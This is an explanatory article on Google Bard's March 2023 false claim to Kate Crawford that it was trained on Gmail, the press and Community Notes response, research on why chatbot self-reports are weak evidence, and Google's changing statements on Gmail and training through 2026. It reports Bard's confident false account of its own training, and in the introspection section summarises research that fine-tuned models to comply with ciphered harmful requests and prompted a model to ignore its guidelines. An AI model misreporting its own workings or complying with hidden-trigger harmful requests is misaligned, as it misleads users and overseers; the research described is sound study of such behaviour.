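# Google Bard's False Claim to Kate Crawford That It Was Trained on Gmail, March 2023

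## What Bard said and how it was reported

Bard was a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Google opened it to the public on 21 March 2023. That day Kate Crawford, a researcher who studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, asked it where its dataset came from, and its answer listed Gmail, Google's email service, among the sources. Crawford posted a screenshot on Twitter, Google replied within hours that Bard had made a mistake, and the technology press covered the exchange over the next two days. The exchange raised two questions that outlasted Bard: how an outsider can find out which text a company used to build a chatbot, and whether the chatbot's own answer is any evidence.

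### A hurried launch

OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft began giving people access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In a promotional video, Bard got a question about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong, and investors sold Google shares. ACS (2023), Australia's professional body for computing, put the one-day loss in Google's market value at $140 billion, evidently in Australian dollars. Google opened a public waitlist for Bard six weeks after announcing it. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, presented this as an attempt to counter Microsoft's early lead.

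Google released Bard only to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who joined a waitlist. Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that Google had previously limited Bard to chosen testers, including about 80,000 of its own employees. The launch announcement by two Google vice-presidents, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), called Bard "an early experiment" and warned that such systems can give false information "while presenting it confidently". A pop-up on the site also warned that Bard would not always get things right.

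In a memo to staff that day, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also warned that people would surprise the company once they began testing Bard and that "things will go wrong."

Google renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024, and it now runs on models that also carry that name.

### How Bard produced an answer

At its launch Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a family of large language models developed by Google. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a question by predicting which words are likely to come next, adding one of them to the text, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Hsiao and Collins called such a model "a prediction engine". They wrote that Bard did not always pick the most likely word, because the results would not be very creative. The same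 question could therefore get different answers, and Bard often offered several drafts to choose from.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's learning. Developers run the model over many kinds of text, and each time it predicts the next piece, they adjust its internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to what the writer wrote. Fine-tuning comes later and uses chosen examples or human ratings. In his blog post *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) mentions annotators who mark a model's responses as satisfactory or not. Fine-tuning turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and shapes how the chatbot describes itself.

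Nothing in the word-by-word loop checks a sentence against the facts. When a model fluently and confidently states something false or baseless, the statement is called a hallucination, and Google's own launch post included an example. When a user asked for easy indoor plants, Bard gave the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. Bard's version looks like Latin and has the correct genus, so a reader who did not know the plant would have no reason to doubt it.

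Training data is the text a model learned from, in pretraining or fine-tuning. It is easy to confuse with text that a chatbot fetches while answering. Access at answer time doesn't change the model. The program runs a search or opens a document and adds the result to the conversation, hidden from the user, and the model uses that text to write its answer. Bard could already do this with Google's search results at launch, as Willison pointed out. In September 2023 Google extended it to Gmail, Maps and YouTube, according to Fortune (2023). Bard could then fetch and summarise a message from a user's inbox without having been trained on anyone's mail. Crawford asked about training data, six months before Google connected Bard to Gmail.

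### The question and the answer

Crawford knew the subject well. Her Microsoft profile lists her as a Senior Principal Researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, and she had published the book *Atlas of AI* in 2021. A month after the exchange, AI Magazine (2023) listed the same post, along with professorships at the University of Southern California and the University of Sydney and her role in founding the AI Now Institute at New York University.

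Crawford's employer was the company that Google was trying to catch up with. This matters little because the story depends very little on her word. Google said the answer in the screenshot was false but never disputed that Bard had produced it.

The question, as Willison transcribed it, was "where does Bard's dataset come from?" Bard's reply sorted the sources into three groups:

- publicly available datasets of text and code from the web, with Wikipedia and two programmers' sites, GitHub and Stack Overflow, as examples;
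- "Google's internal data", which the reply explained as "data from Google Search, Gmail, and other products";
- data from outside companies that had partnered with Google to provide it for Bard's training.

Bard's answer ended with the statement that the specific sources "are not publicly available", but that Google AI had called the dataset "as comprehensive as possible".

Gmail appears in the middle of this list without explanation. The reply did not specify whose mail Google had supposedly used, from which years, or whether it meant the messages themselves or something like spam statistics. It mentioned Gmail in the same tone as Wikipedia, with no sign that one was less certain than the other. The quotation at the end looks like a citation but has no document or date attached. Whatever its basis, the statement that the sources were not public implied that readers could not check them.

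Commenting on the screenshot, Crawford asked whether anyone was "a little concerned that Bard is saying its training dataset includes... Gmail?" She then wrote, as quoted by AppleInsider, that she assumed the answer was "flat out wrong", because if it were true Google would be crossing "serious legal boundaries".

Crawford reported Bard's answer and said she thought it was false, adding that Google would be in legal trouble if she was mistaken. She did not claim that Google had trained Bard on Gmail. But her post opened with her concern and included a picture of the answer, so someone who read only the first line could easily miss that she thought the answer was false.

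### Revelation or error

AppleInsider covered the exchange on 21 March, after Google had denied the claim, and told its readers that Bard was wrong. The next morning, the Indian magazine Business Today published *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard reveals it was trained with users’ Gmail data* (Chakravarti, 2023). The word "reveals" implies that the claim was true, though the headline added that Google had reacted. Further down, the article reported Google's denial and warned that a system like Bard may well "hallucinate and present fiction as facts", but people who read only the headline saw the claim presented as fact.

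Other outlets worded their headlines more cautiously. Business Insider's *Google's new Bard chatbot told an AI expert it was trained using Gmail data* (2023) reported Bard's claim without endorsing it, and the same headline included Google's statement that the claim was inaccurate. TechRadar's *Don't worry, Google's Bard isn't trained using your private Gmails* went as far as Business Today had, but in the opposite direction, by stating the denial as fact when the article's only support for it was Google's reply on Twitter. The most exact wording came last, on 27 March, in The Register's *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard on your private emails* (2023), which reported only what Google had told The Register directly.

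The claim also changed as it was reported. Neither Bard's answer nor Crawford's post contained the word "private", but TechRadar and The Register both used it in their headlines and addressed the reader as the owner of the mail. A vague entry under "internal data" had become a question about readers' own email. That may explain why people cared, but it went beyond what Bard had written.

Crawford, who started the story, doubted Bard's answer, but not every report mentioned this. AppleInsider and Business Insider quoted her doubt, and ACS paraphrased it. Chakravarti, TechRadar and The Register left it out, describing Crawford, or an unnamed researcher, as having shared the answer or been surprised by it.

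Unlike the other reports, The Register cited a person who supported Bard's claim. Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee known for his belief that LaMDA was sentient, had said that Google did use text from Gmail. The Register gave no evidence for this. His statement still differed from Bard's answer, because a former employee may have seen or heard something at the company.

Another of Bard's answers also embarrassed Google that Tuesday. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher in Hong Kong, asked Bard whose side it would take in the US Justice Department's antitrust suit against Google. Bard sided with the department and said it hoped the court would order Google to break up its monopoly. Prakash presented this reply as a first instance of what Pichai had predicted in his memo, and Business Insider did the same with the Gmail answer. Anyone could see that Bard's opinion of the lawsuit was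 not Google's, but the Gmail answer concerned a dataset that Google kept private, so people outside the company had to decide whom to believe.

### The notes that Twitter users proposed

Some of that deciding happened on Twitter, where users could propose short notes adding context to other people's posts. These Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, became visible to everyone only after users with differing outlooks rated them helpful. An archive holds the texts of several notes.

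The main note appears in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), which records that a user rated it helpful shortly after 2 a.m. UTC on 22 March. The note's author wrote that Alphabet and Google "have confirmed that this is an error" and linked to Google's reply and two press articles, one of them from AppleInsider. The rating record does not identify the post, but it was very probably Crawford's, since another user complained about a note on her post less than two hours later.

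That complaint appears in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) as a counter-note on Crawford's own post. Its author argued that the post showed what Bard had reported, so the correction belonged in a reply. A second counter-note on the same post, which Birdwatch Archive dates to 23 March, was angrier. Its author wrote that Crawford had presented facts and asked a question, and called the existing note "Google propaganda". Both objectors were right that Crawford had written nothing false, and a note under her name could make Bard's error look like hers. The charge of propaganda was overblown, but the word "confirmed" was a real weakness because it suggests that someone had checked, when Google had only stated its position.

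A post by someone other than Crawford received two conflicting notes, both in Birdwatch Archive, within 15 minutes on the afternoon of 22 March. The first note said that Google had denied the claim. The second said that the post was "correct when written" but out of date, and that Google had only called the answer an error, not denied anything. As proof, it quoted Google's reply but stopped just before the sentence in which Google said that Bard was not trained on Gmail data.

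By that evening, people were also arguing about the notes themselves. Someone claimed in another post that Google had added the note to Crawford's. A user proposed a correction, preserved in Birdwatch Archive, which explained that Twitter's users write the notes and pointed to Crawford's post as the one that carried the note. The archive last recorded the status of this correction, the two counter-notes and the two rival notes on 23 and 24 March. All five still needed more ratings, so under Twitter's rule they were not shown publicly.

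## Why a chatbot's account of its own training is weak evidence

In his post of 22 March 2023, Willison accepted Google's denial and tried to explain how Bard could have named Gmail as a source anyway. He had no access to Bard's code or training data, so he reasoned from how such models generally behave. Some parts of his explanation are more convincing than others.

### How Bard could arrive at Gmail

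Willison argued that once Bard had written "Google's internal data", a mention of Google Search, Gmail and other products was simply a likely continuation. A language model has no internal mechanism that marks a question about itself as one that requires looking something up. Developers often give a chatbot its name and maker in a hidden instruction before the conversation, but such an instruction doesn't list the training data. This part of the explanation assumes only next-word prediction. Bard could have produced the same words if Google had trained it on Gmail, so Willison's explanation shows how the claim could appear without being true, but not that it was false.

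He also pointed out that a model's training text is written before the model is finished, so that text can't describe the finished model. ChatGPT could answer detailed questions about GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that people had discussed online for years, but not about its own latest version.

A model lacks information about its own training data by default, because its pretraining text was written before the model existed. But Google could have chosen that text, written down what was in it, and taught Bard the description during fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining.

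Fine-tuning may have made Bard more likely to give a false account of its training. Willison thought it likely that human ratings had guided Bard's answers, and noted that Google had apparently asked its whole staff to help in February. A rater who doesn't know the dataset can't penalise a false entry in a tidy list of sources, and may well prefer the list to an admission of ignorance. This is a reasonable guess about Bard, but Willison had no record of how anyone rated its answers about its training.

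Finally, Bard could search the web. Willison said it should have looked up its own dataset, found Google's published description of LaMDA, and answered from that. Evidently Bard either didn't run such a search or garbled the result. Willison expected a better answer within a day or two, because search can improve a chatbot's replies without retraining. If the search had worked, readers could have checked Google's description themselves, with little need to rely on Bard's word.

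### Teaching a model facts about itself

Developers can and do teach a model true statements about itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly states it is GPT-4o from OpenAI. The model probably got this from fine-tuning examples or its hidden instructions.

A small amount of text can change how a model describes itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas of what a model means by "I", such as its file of internal numbers or the single process now running. They fine-tuned five openly available models on each set, then asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self. Before this training, fewer than 1% of the models' answers were yes. Afterwards, the figure was 70% for versions taught to identify with their internal numbers and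 zero for versions taught to identify with the running process. The same method could teach any of the five ideas, even though they contradict one another. A model's correct description of itself is therefore mainly evidence that its developer supplied a correct description.

### What one answer is worth

A chatbot's unreliable answer can still be evidence for a claim if the chatbot would be less likely to give that answer when the claim is false. The strength of the evidence depends on how much less likely.

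Suppose that before seeing Crawford's screenshot, a reader put the chance that Google had trained Bard on Gmail at 5%. Suppose also that Bard would name Gmail 30% of the time if Google had used mail, and 25% of the time if it had not. In 10,000 imaginary cases, Google used mail in 500, and Bard names Gmail in 150 of those. In the other 9,500 cases Bard names Gmail 2,375 times. So 150 of the 2,525 answers that name Gmail come from a chatbot that learned from mail:

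(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 0.059

The screenshot should raise the reader's belief that Bard was trained on Gmail from 5% to about 5.9%. If a Bard not trained on Gmail had named it only 1% of the time, the same screenshot would have raised that belief to 61%. Willison's argument about likely continuations is, in effect, that Bard would name Gmail at similar rates whether or not it had been trained on it.

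Asking Bard the question a thousand times would have measured how often it named Gmail. But that rate would have been weak evidence of whether Bard was trained on Gmail, because outsiders had no version of Bard with a different training history for comparison.

In an informal retest two months after the launch, Bard's answers changed with the wording of the question. MacKinnon (2023), in *Why won’t Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained*, put Crawford's exact question to Bard, which replied that it was only a language model and could not help. MacKinnon then asked whether it had ever seen a real Gmail. Bard replied that it had not personally seen a Gmail account, but had "access to a massive dataset of Gmail emails" and had used it for training. When asked to draft an unambiguous statement for Google, it wrote that Google used limited Gmail data, though only data that Google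 did not consider personal.

MacKinnon was writing for Skiff, which sold a rival email service, and the article gives one reply per question. Even so, MacKinnon conceded that Bard's repeated claims could not count as evidence either way. Bard's refusal was no better as evidence, because Google had presumably changed how Bard handled such questions, in line with its stated view that Bard could not determine these facts. The change did not affect Bard's reply to a slightly different question. Including the word "Gmail" in a question also makes an answer about Gmail more likely, whatever the training data.

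### Tracing self-descriptions to their source

For some smaller models, researchers can inspect both the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) used two such model families to find out where a model's statements about itself come from. Pythia learned from the Pile, a collection of text that predates the spread of chatbot transcripts, while OLMo 2 learned from newer text that includes some. OLMo 2's developers also released three versions from after pretraining: one fine-tuned on example dialogues, one trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, and the finished assistant.

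Šekrst tested 66 pretraining checkpoints and the three later versions of OLMo 2, using items from a set of forty fixed in advance. The items concerned inner life, such as whether the model was conscious or feared being shut down. Ten of them appeared in five settings, including a plain question, a story about a chatbot, and a prompt that began by telling the model it had no inner life. The models produced about 90,000 continuations. Šekrst then counted stock phrases in the training text. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Dolma is a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text.

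| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The models' behaviour followed these counts. Among 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model, only 62 contained a first-person statement about being an AI, and inspection showed that all 62 were accidents. OLMo 2 could already imitate a talking machine before fine-tuning, but 74% of its first-person AI statements came in the story setting. Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining text were not enough to teach the familiar disclaimers, contrary to Šekrst's prediction. After "As an AI language model, I don't have", the pretrained model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.1% among six candidate words, which had not risen over four trillion tokens of training.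 Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of chosen dialogues raised it to 25%.

The finished assistant did not give a stable account of itself either. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when asked, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When Šekrst asked it for a diary entry written as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and jogs in the park. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak cut its first-person AI statements from 34% of continuations to 5%.

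Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a self-report as evidence of what it reports. Under the reference condition, the "I" in the report must refer to the system that produces it. Under the causation condition, the reported state must help cause the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining uses the same words as a live remark, but it isn't evidence of today's weather. Pythia and the pretrained OLMo 2 failed the reference condition. For the later versions, Šekrst concluded only that nobody had shown that the causation condition holds, and applied this equally to claims and denials of consciousness.

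These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, or internal numbers, far fewer than leading chatbots have, and the tests did not ask about training data. The two conditions still help in judging Bard's answer. The answer referred to Bard by name, so it met the condition on reference. The condition on causation is harder to apply, because training data plays some part in everything a model writes. The test is whether Bard would have answered differently if Google had left out the mail and kept everything else the same. In the invented example, that difference is the gap between 30% and 25%. If Google had trained Bard to deny that it learned from Gmail, the denial would have failed in the same way, since it would only have repeated Google's own position.

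### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name the wrong company as their developer, even though this should be among the easiest facts for them to get right. The name is short and public, and the company has every reason to teach it. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract chatbots' hidden instructions, found that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI.

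Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, expected models to cope with a direct question about who developed them, so they hid the question inside puzzles and stories. One prompt imagined a museum exhibit about the model fifty years from now and asked how the label would complete "This creation was developed by". Across 16 models, the share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%. The false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An AI model judged every conversation, and when Krishna and Jain checked some verdicts by hand, they found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. The percentages are therefore imprecise, and they describe models given deliberately difficult prompts rather than models in ordinary use.

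One possible cause is that developers train models on the output of other companies' chatbots, and the models learn those chatbots' names from it. Krishna and Jain say their results suggest this but don't prove it. The error rate fell from 74% to 14% between two releases of Alibaba's Qwen, and from 61% to 11% between two releases of Moonshot's Kimi, so developers can evidently fix the name when they want to. They have less reason to teach a model its training sources, because that list is longer and often secret.

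### What models can report about themselves

Other experiments have found models that report correctly on something inside themselves, which might seem to make Bard's claim more credible. These experiments test for what philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels directly but others must infer from outward signs. A model has privileged access only if it reports on itself more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence could.

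Binder and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one model, Llama 70B, to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number it gave would be even. They then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same facts about Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, but the ability did not extend to long outputs such as stories. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) found no such advantage across 21 open models. A model's statements about grammar and likely next words matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-identical model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall results mixed.

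*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity associated with a word such as "dust", added that pattern while the model was working, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought. This is evidence of a limited ability, although Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail.

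Follow-up work suggests that detecting a change is easier for models than identifying it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked three smaller models which of ten positions in a text had received an injection. The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% by chance. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two large open models. These models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. About three-quarters of one model's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". When that model could not identify the concept, it defaulted to a common word, much as Willison supposed Bard had done with Gmail.

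In all these experiments, what the model is asked to report is present in it while it answers, but its training documents are not. Each document slightly shifts the model's internal numbers during training, and the model keeps the combined result without a label for each source. So even a model that can sometimes detect a disturbance in its current activity has nothing obvious to inspect when someone asks whether a batch of text came from Gmail or a web forum.

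The closest research concerns behaviour that a model picks up in fine-tuning. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have particular habits and then asked about them. Qwen3 models named the habit less than 10% of the time unaided, but the largest reached 77% with a small add-on trained to draw out such reports. The researchers also fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in cipher. With the add-on, replies from seven of the nine revealed the harmful compliance at least once, but they did not mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write. Crawford had asked Bard about its training text, whereas these models could report an effect of their training while leaving out the text behind it.

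## What Google said about Gmail and its chatbot, 2023 to 2026

Google's statements are better evidence than Bard's answer because Google, unlike Bard, was in a position to know what Bard was trained on. But Google also had a strong motive to deny using people's email, which by Crawford's account could have put it in legal trouble. It denied more in some statements than in others.

### The denials of 2023 and their later versions

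Google first replied to Crawford on 21 March 2023 from the Twitter account of Workspace, its suite of office services that includes Gmail. MacKinnon quotes the reply, which said that Bard was an early experiment that would make mistakes and that it "is not trained on Gmail data."

Crawford then asked Google to confirm that Bard had hallucinated and that there was "no Gmail data included whatsoever in the training process". Google replied in a tweet that "no private data will be used during Barbs training process", misspelling Bard's name. It soon deleted the tweet and did not post a corrected one.

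The deleted answer was weaker than the first reply in most respects, though MacKinnon considers it stronger. Crawford had asked about past training on Gmail data of any kind. Google answered in the future tense and only about private data, which leaves out anything Google doesn't regard as private. The deleted answer was broader only in covering private data from services other than Gmail. The misspelled name might explain why Google deleted it, but not why Google didn't repost it with the name corrected.

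Later that week, a Google representative told The Register that Bard's answer was an example of the misleading information such models can produce. The representative said Google did not use "personal data from your Gmail" or other private services "to improve Bard". By the end of May, Google had added the same sentence to Bard's FAQ. Google also warned there that Bard might occasionally claim to use personal information from Gmail, and said that this was inaccurate and that Bard "does not have the ability to determine these facts".

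Google kept this entry when it renamed the chatbot. By April 2025, it had changed "to improve Bard" to "to train Gemini's generative machine-learning technologies" in its *Gemini Apps FAQ*. Google also wrote there that Gemini "often misrepresents how it works", for instance when people ask how it was trained. A year later, Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* gave a milder warning that Gemini "can misrepresent" how it works, and no longer mentioned Gmail.

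| Date | Google's wording | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023, first reply to Crawford | "It is not trained on Gmail data" | Any Gmail data in Bard's training |
| Soon afterwards, deleted | "no private data will be used" | Future training on private data |
| March 2023, to The Register, and by May in the Bard FAQ | No "personal data from your Gmail" used "to improve Bard" | Present use of personal data from Gmail to improve Bard |
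| April 2025, Gemini FAQ | No "personal data from your Gmail" used "to train" Gemini's technologies | Present training on personal data from Gmail |
| April 2026, help page | Gemini "can misrepresent how it works" | Nothing about Gmail |

### Skiff's argument from the wording

In the May 2023 article for Skiff, whose rival email service stood to gain from distrust of Gmail, MacKinnon cited three features of Google's wording to argue that the company had never actually denied training Bard on Gmail data.

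Google had denied using "personal" data from Gmail, so the denial covered only what Google considered personal, which might not include an email with the names removed. The word "improve" could refer only to changes made to Bard after its launch, and not to the training that produced it. The present-tense phrases "is not trained" and "do not use" could both be true even if Google had used Gmail data in the past and then stopped.

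MacKinnon had reasons to read Google's words this closely. Government agencies had fined Google several times over misleading claims about privacy. Google had also trained Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes users' sentences, on users' emails. Blake Lemoine claimed that Bard shared underlying technology with Smart Compose.

The argument fails against Google's first reply, which contains neither "personal" nor "improve". The reply's present tense also leaves little room for earlier training. "It is not trained on Gmail data" describes how Bard was made, just as "this cake is not made with nuts" describes how a cake was baked. If Google had trained Bard on Gmail data before the launch, the reply would have been false by any normal reading, so MacKinnon was wrong to write that Google had never denied doing so.

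The argument is stronger against Google's later statements. Google said "Gmail data" on Tuesday, switched to "personal data from your Gmail" within the week, and kept that phrase for at least two years. Lawyers often prefer "personal data" because it is a defined term. European law defines it broadly as any information relating to an identifiable person, which covers nearly all email but not truly anonymized text. The change may only reflect legal habit, but it made the later denials narrower than the first. Google could have removed the doubt with one sentence in the past tense.

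The change from "improve" to "train" in the Gemini FAQ closed one of MacKinnon's three gaps. It came too late to settle whether Bard had been trained on Gmail when it answered Crawford, because by 2025 Google was writing about Gemini's models, not the version of LaMDA that Bard used then. Google's plainest denial about that version is still a one-line tweet signed with an employee's initials.

### Bard gains access to Gmail

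On 19 September 2023 Google let users connect Bard to their Gmail, Docs and Drive. Pinsky (2023), in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, gave the example of a group planning a trip to the Grand Canyon. Bard could search their emails for dates that suited everyone, then look up flights and hotels. Bard would use this personal content to answer requests, but Pinsky promised that Google would not use it for advertising or "to train the Bard model", and that human reviewers would not see it. Google repeated the promise in October in *Our responsible approach to building guardrails for generative AI*.

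The terms still matched it the following spring. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2024), Google barred human reviewers from seeing personal content that Gemini took from Workspace and said it did not use that content to improve its generative models. In the accompanying answers to privacy questions, Google also addressed past training, as MacKinnon had wanted, and wrote that the models behind Gemini "were pre-trained on a variety of data from publicly available sources". But it did not say that they had learned only from such sources, and the sentence did not cover fine-tuning.

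### The smart features dispute of November 2025

In November 2025, people who had misread a settings page again spread the claim that Google trained its AI on Gmail. Dave Jones, who makes technology videos on YouTube, warned on X that Google had automatically opted Gmail users in to letting it use their private messages and attachments "to train AI models". PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash* put the post's audience at 7.9 million. The security company Malwarebytes published a similar warning on 20 November.

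Jones and Malwarebytes were describing Gmail's smart features, such as sorting messages into categories. People who turn these on agree to let Google use their content and activity to personalise their experience. TechSpot reported that both took this to mean that Google could train AI on their data. Google had recently reworded the settings and made them more prominent, so many users were noticing an old option for the first time.

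Google replied on X on 21 November. According to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*, the company said it had not changed anyone's settings and, "We do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model." This was its broadest denial since the first reply to Crawford. It used "Gmail content" in place of "personal data" and "train" in place of "improve". Google also said it was always transparent about changes to its terms.

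The next day Malwarebytes (2025) corrected its article, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”*, and admitted that it had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding". It had reviewed Google's documentation and other press reports and found that they did not support its claim. The correction was right, because the claim had been based only on the settings page. But Malwarebytes had not examined the training data.

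### Personal Intelligence and the word "directly"

Less than eight weeks later, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, a feature that required a more careful denial. It lets Gemini use a user's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history to tailor its answers. Woodward (2026) announced it in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* on 14 January for paying subscribers in the United States. It is off by default.

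Woodward, a Google vice-president, wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox". Google trained instead on "limited info", such as users' prompts and Gemini's responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data, according to Woodward. Woodward had asked Gemini for a minivan's licence plate number, which it found in a photo. Woodward explained that training on such a conversation was meant to teach Gemini that it could find a plate number when asked, not to teach it the number itself.

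Google's help pages explain more fully what "directly" leaves out. *About personalization with Connected Apps*, as it stood in June 2026, gives the example of a user who asks for a list of restaurants for a coming trip. Gemini may search the user's email for the hotel booking, the flight itinerary and restaurants from earlier trips. It summarises what it finds and recommends places near the hotel. Google can then train its models on the request, the answer, information about how the model produced the answer, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini drew from the emails.

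Google therefore does not train on the whole mailbox, and it leaves out any message that Gemini never uses for an answer. But when an email is short or especially relevant, Google writes, "the summary may just be the email or file." A two-line message confirming a dentist's appointment could become training data in full, apart from any personal details Google removes, and the sender would have no say in it.

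Under these terms, fetching an email to answer a question now puts text from it into a record that Google may use to train later models. Bard's answer to Crawford was still false, because Bard had no access to anyone's mail in March 2023. But the terms make the Gemini FAQ's old denial hard to defend for people who connect their accounts, which may be why Google dropped Gmail from its warning about what Gemini says about itself. A chatbot that now told a user that Google trains on excerpts from connected Gmail accounts would be right, but its statement would be no better evidence than Bard's was.

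### The terms in late 2026

*Der Nachtrag in Klammern* ("The addendum in brackets", 2026), a German blog post, confirmed on 10 November that the main sentences about training and human review were still on Google's help page. Whether Google trains on a person's connected mail depends mainly on a setting called Keep Activity, which saves conversations with Gemini. The setting is on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026).

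Turning off Keep Activity stops Google from training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback, but it also disconnects Gmail. Google explains in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it that Workspace is unavailable to Gemini while the setting is off. So people can't use this setting to refuse training and still keep Gmail connected to the Gemini app. Disconnecting Gmail later does not remove anything already saved in their Gemini history. They have to delete the history separately, and even then Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them.

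Those reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, see a subset of the data that Gemini processes from connected apps, including summaries and excerpts of emails and, as with training, sometimes the whole message. Google says that before contractors see the data, it takes steps such as separating it from the user's account and reducing personal information, except when dealing with abuse. As the German post points out, separating an email from an account achieves little if the email itself contains a name, an address and a customer number. It is difficult to keep confidential information out of a mailbox, but Google advises people not to connect apps containing any that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

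Users also can't easily predict which emails will enter a chat. The German post describes an anonymous GitHub user's report that Gemini searched Gmail in response to casual questions that did not mention email, such as one about an internet bill. The user published no logs or screenshots, and the post treats the report as unproven. The report is plausible, though, because Woodward's announcement describes Gemini searching Gmail to identify the exact version of the minivan.

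Gmail has its own Gemini assistant, with different terms. As of October 2026, Google says in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* that this assistant uses a person's content to answer requests but not to train generative models. It makes an exception for people with personal accounts who choose to share their Workspace data with the Gemini app or with Search. Google's rules on training and human review are nearly the same for Gmail connected to Search as for Gmail connected to the app. For work accounts, Google rules out both human review and training outside the customer's organisation without permission.

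The shared name makes a true statement easy to misunderstand. Shein (2026) reported in *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* that Gmail's head of product, Blake Barnes, said in April 2026 that Google did not train its AI on personal Gmail data. Barnes was explaining how Gemini works inside the inbox, and the terms there support his statement. But that same month, Google's help page for Search already described training on excerpts from connected mail.

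About six months after that, on 16 October 2026, Google first amended its September 2023 promise by adding a note in brackets directly after it in Pinsky's post. The note says that users can now choose features that connect Workspace to other Google services, and that, depending on their settings, Google can train generative models on some of that data. Human reviewers may also see it "in limited circumstances". Google added a similar note to its October 2023 post. The German post, which discusses only the promise in the October 2023 post, concedes that Google hid nothing, but objects that Google left the promise unchanged above a note that permits the opposite. Its conclusion that the promise no longer holds is fair for anyone who turns on the new features. Google's statement that it doesn't train those models on Workspace data without permission still covers people who have never connected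 Gmail to Gemini or Search.

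## What documents and model outputs show about private email in training

Google published a description of LaMDA's training data more than a year before Crawford questioned Bard. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives the size of the pretraining text as 1.56 trillion words and lists its sources, which do not include Gmail, with percentages that add up to 100.

### LaMDA's published sources

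| Source in the 2022 list | Share | In Bard's answer to Crawford |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from public forums | 50% | Missing |
| C4, a cleaned collection of web pages | 12.5% | Only as "the web" |
| Programming sites, such as question-and-answer sites and tutorials | 12.5% | GitHub and Stack Overflow |
| English Wikipedia | 12.5% | Wikipedia |
| Other English web pages | 6.25% | Only as "the web" |
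| Web pages in other languages | 6.25% | Only as "the web" |

Bard's answer described LaMDA's training data poorly even apart from the Gmail claim. It left out the forum conversations that made up half the data, and it added "Google's internal data" and data from partner companies, neither of which is on the list of sources.

The list is still Google's own account, and it doesn't name the forums. But Google's researchers wrote it for other researchers over a year before the dispute, so they weren't responding to an accusation about Gmail. It is also far more specific than a one-line denial on Twitter, so a former employee or a leaked file could more easily disprove it.

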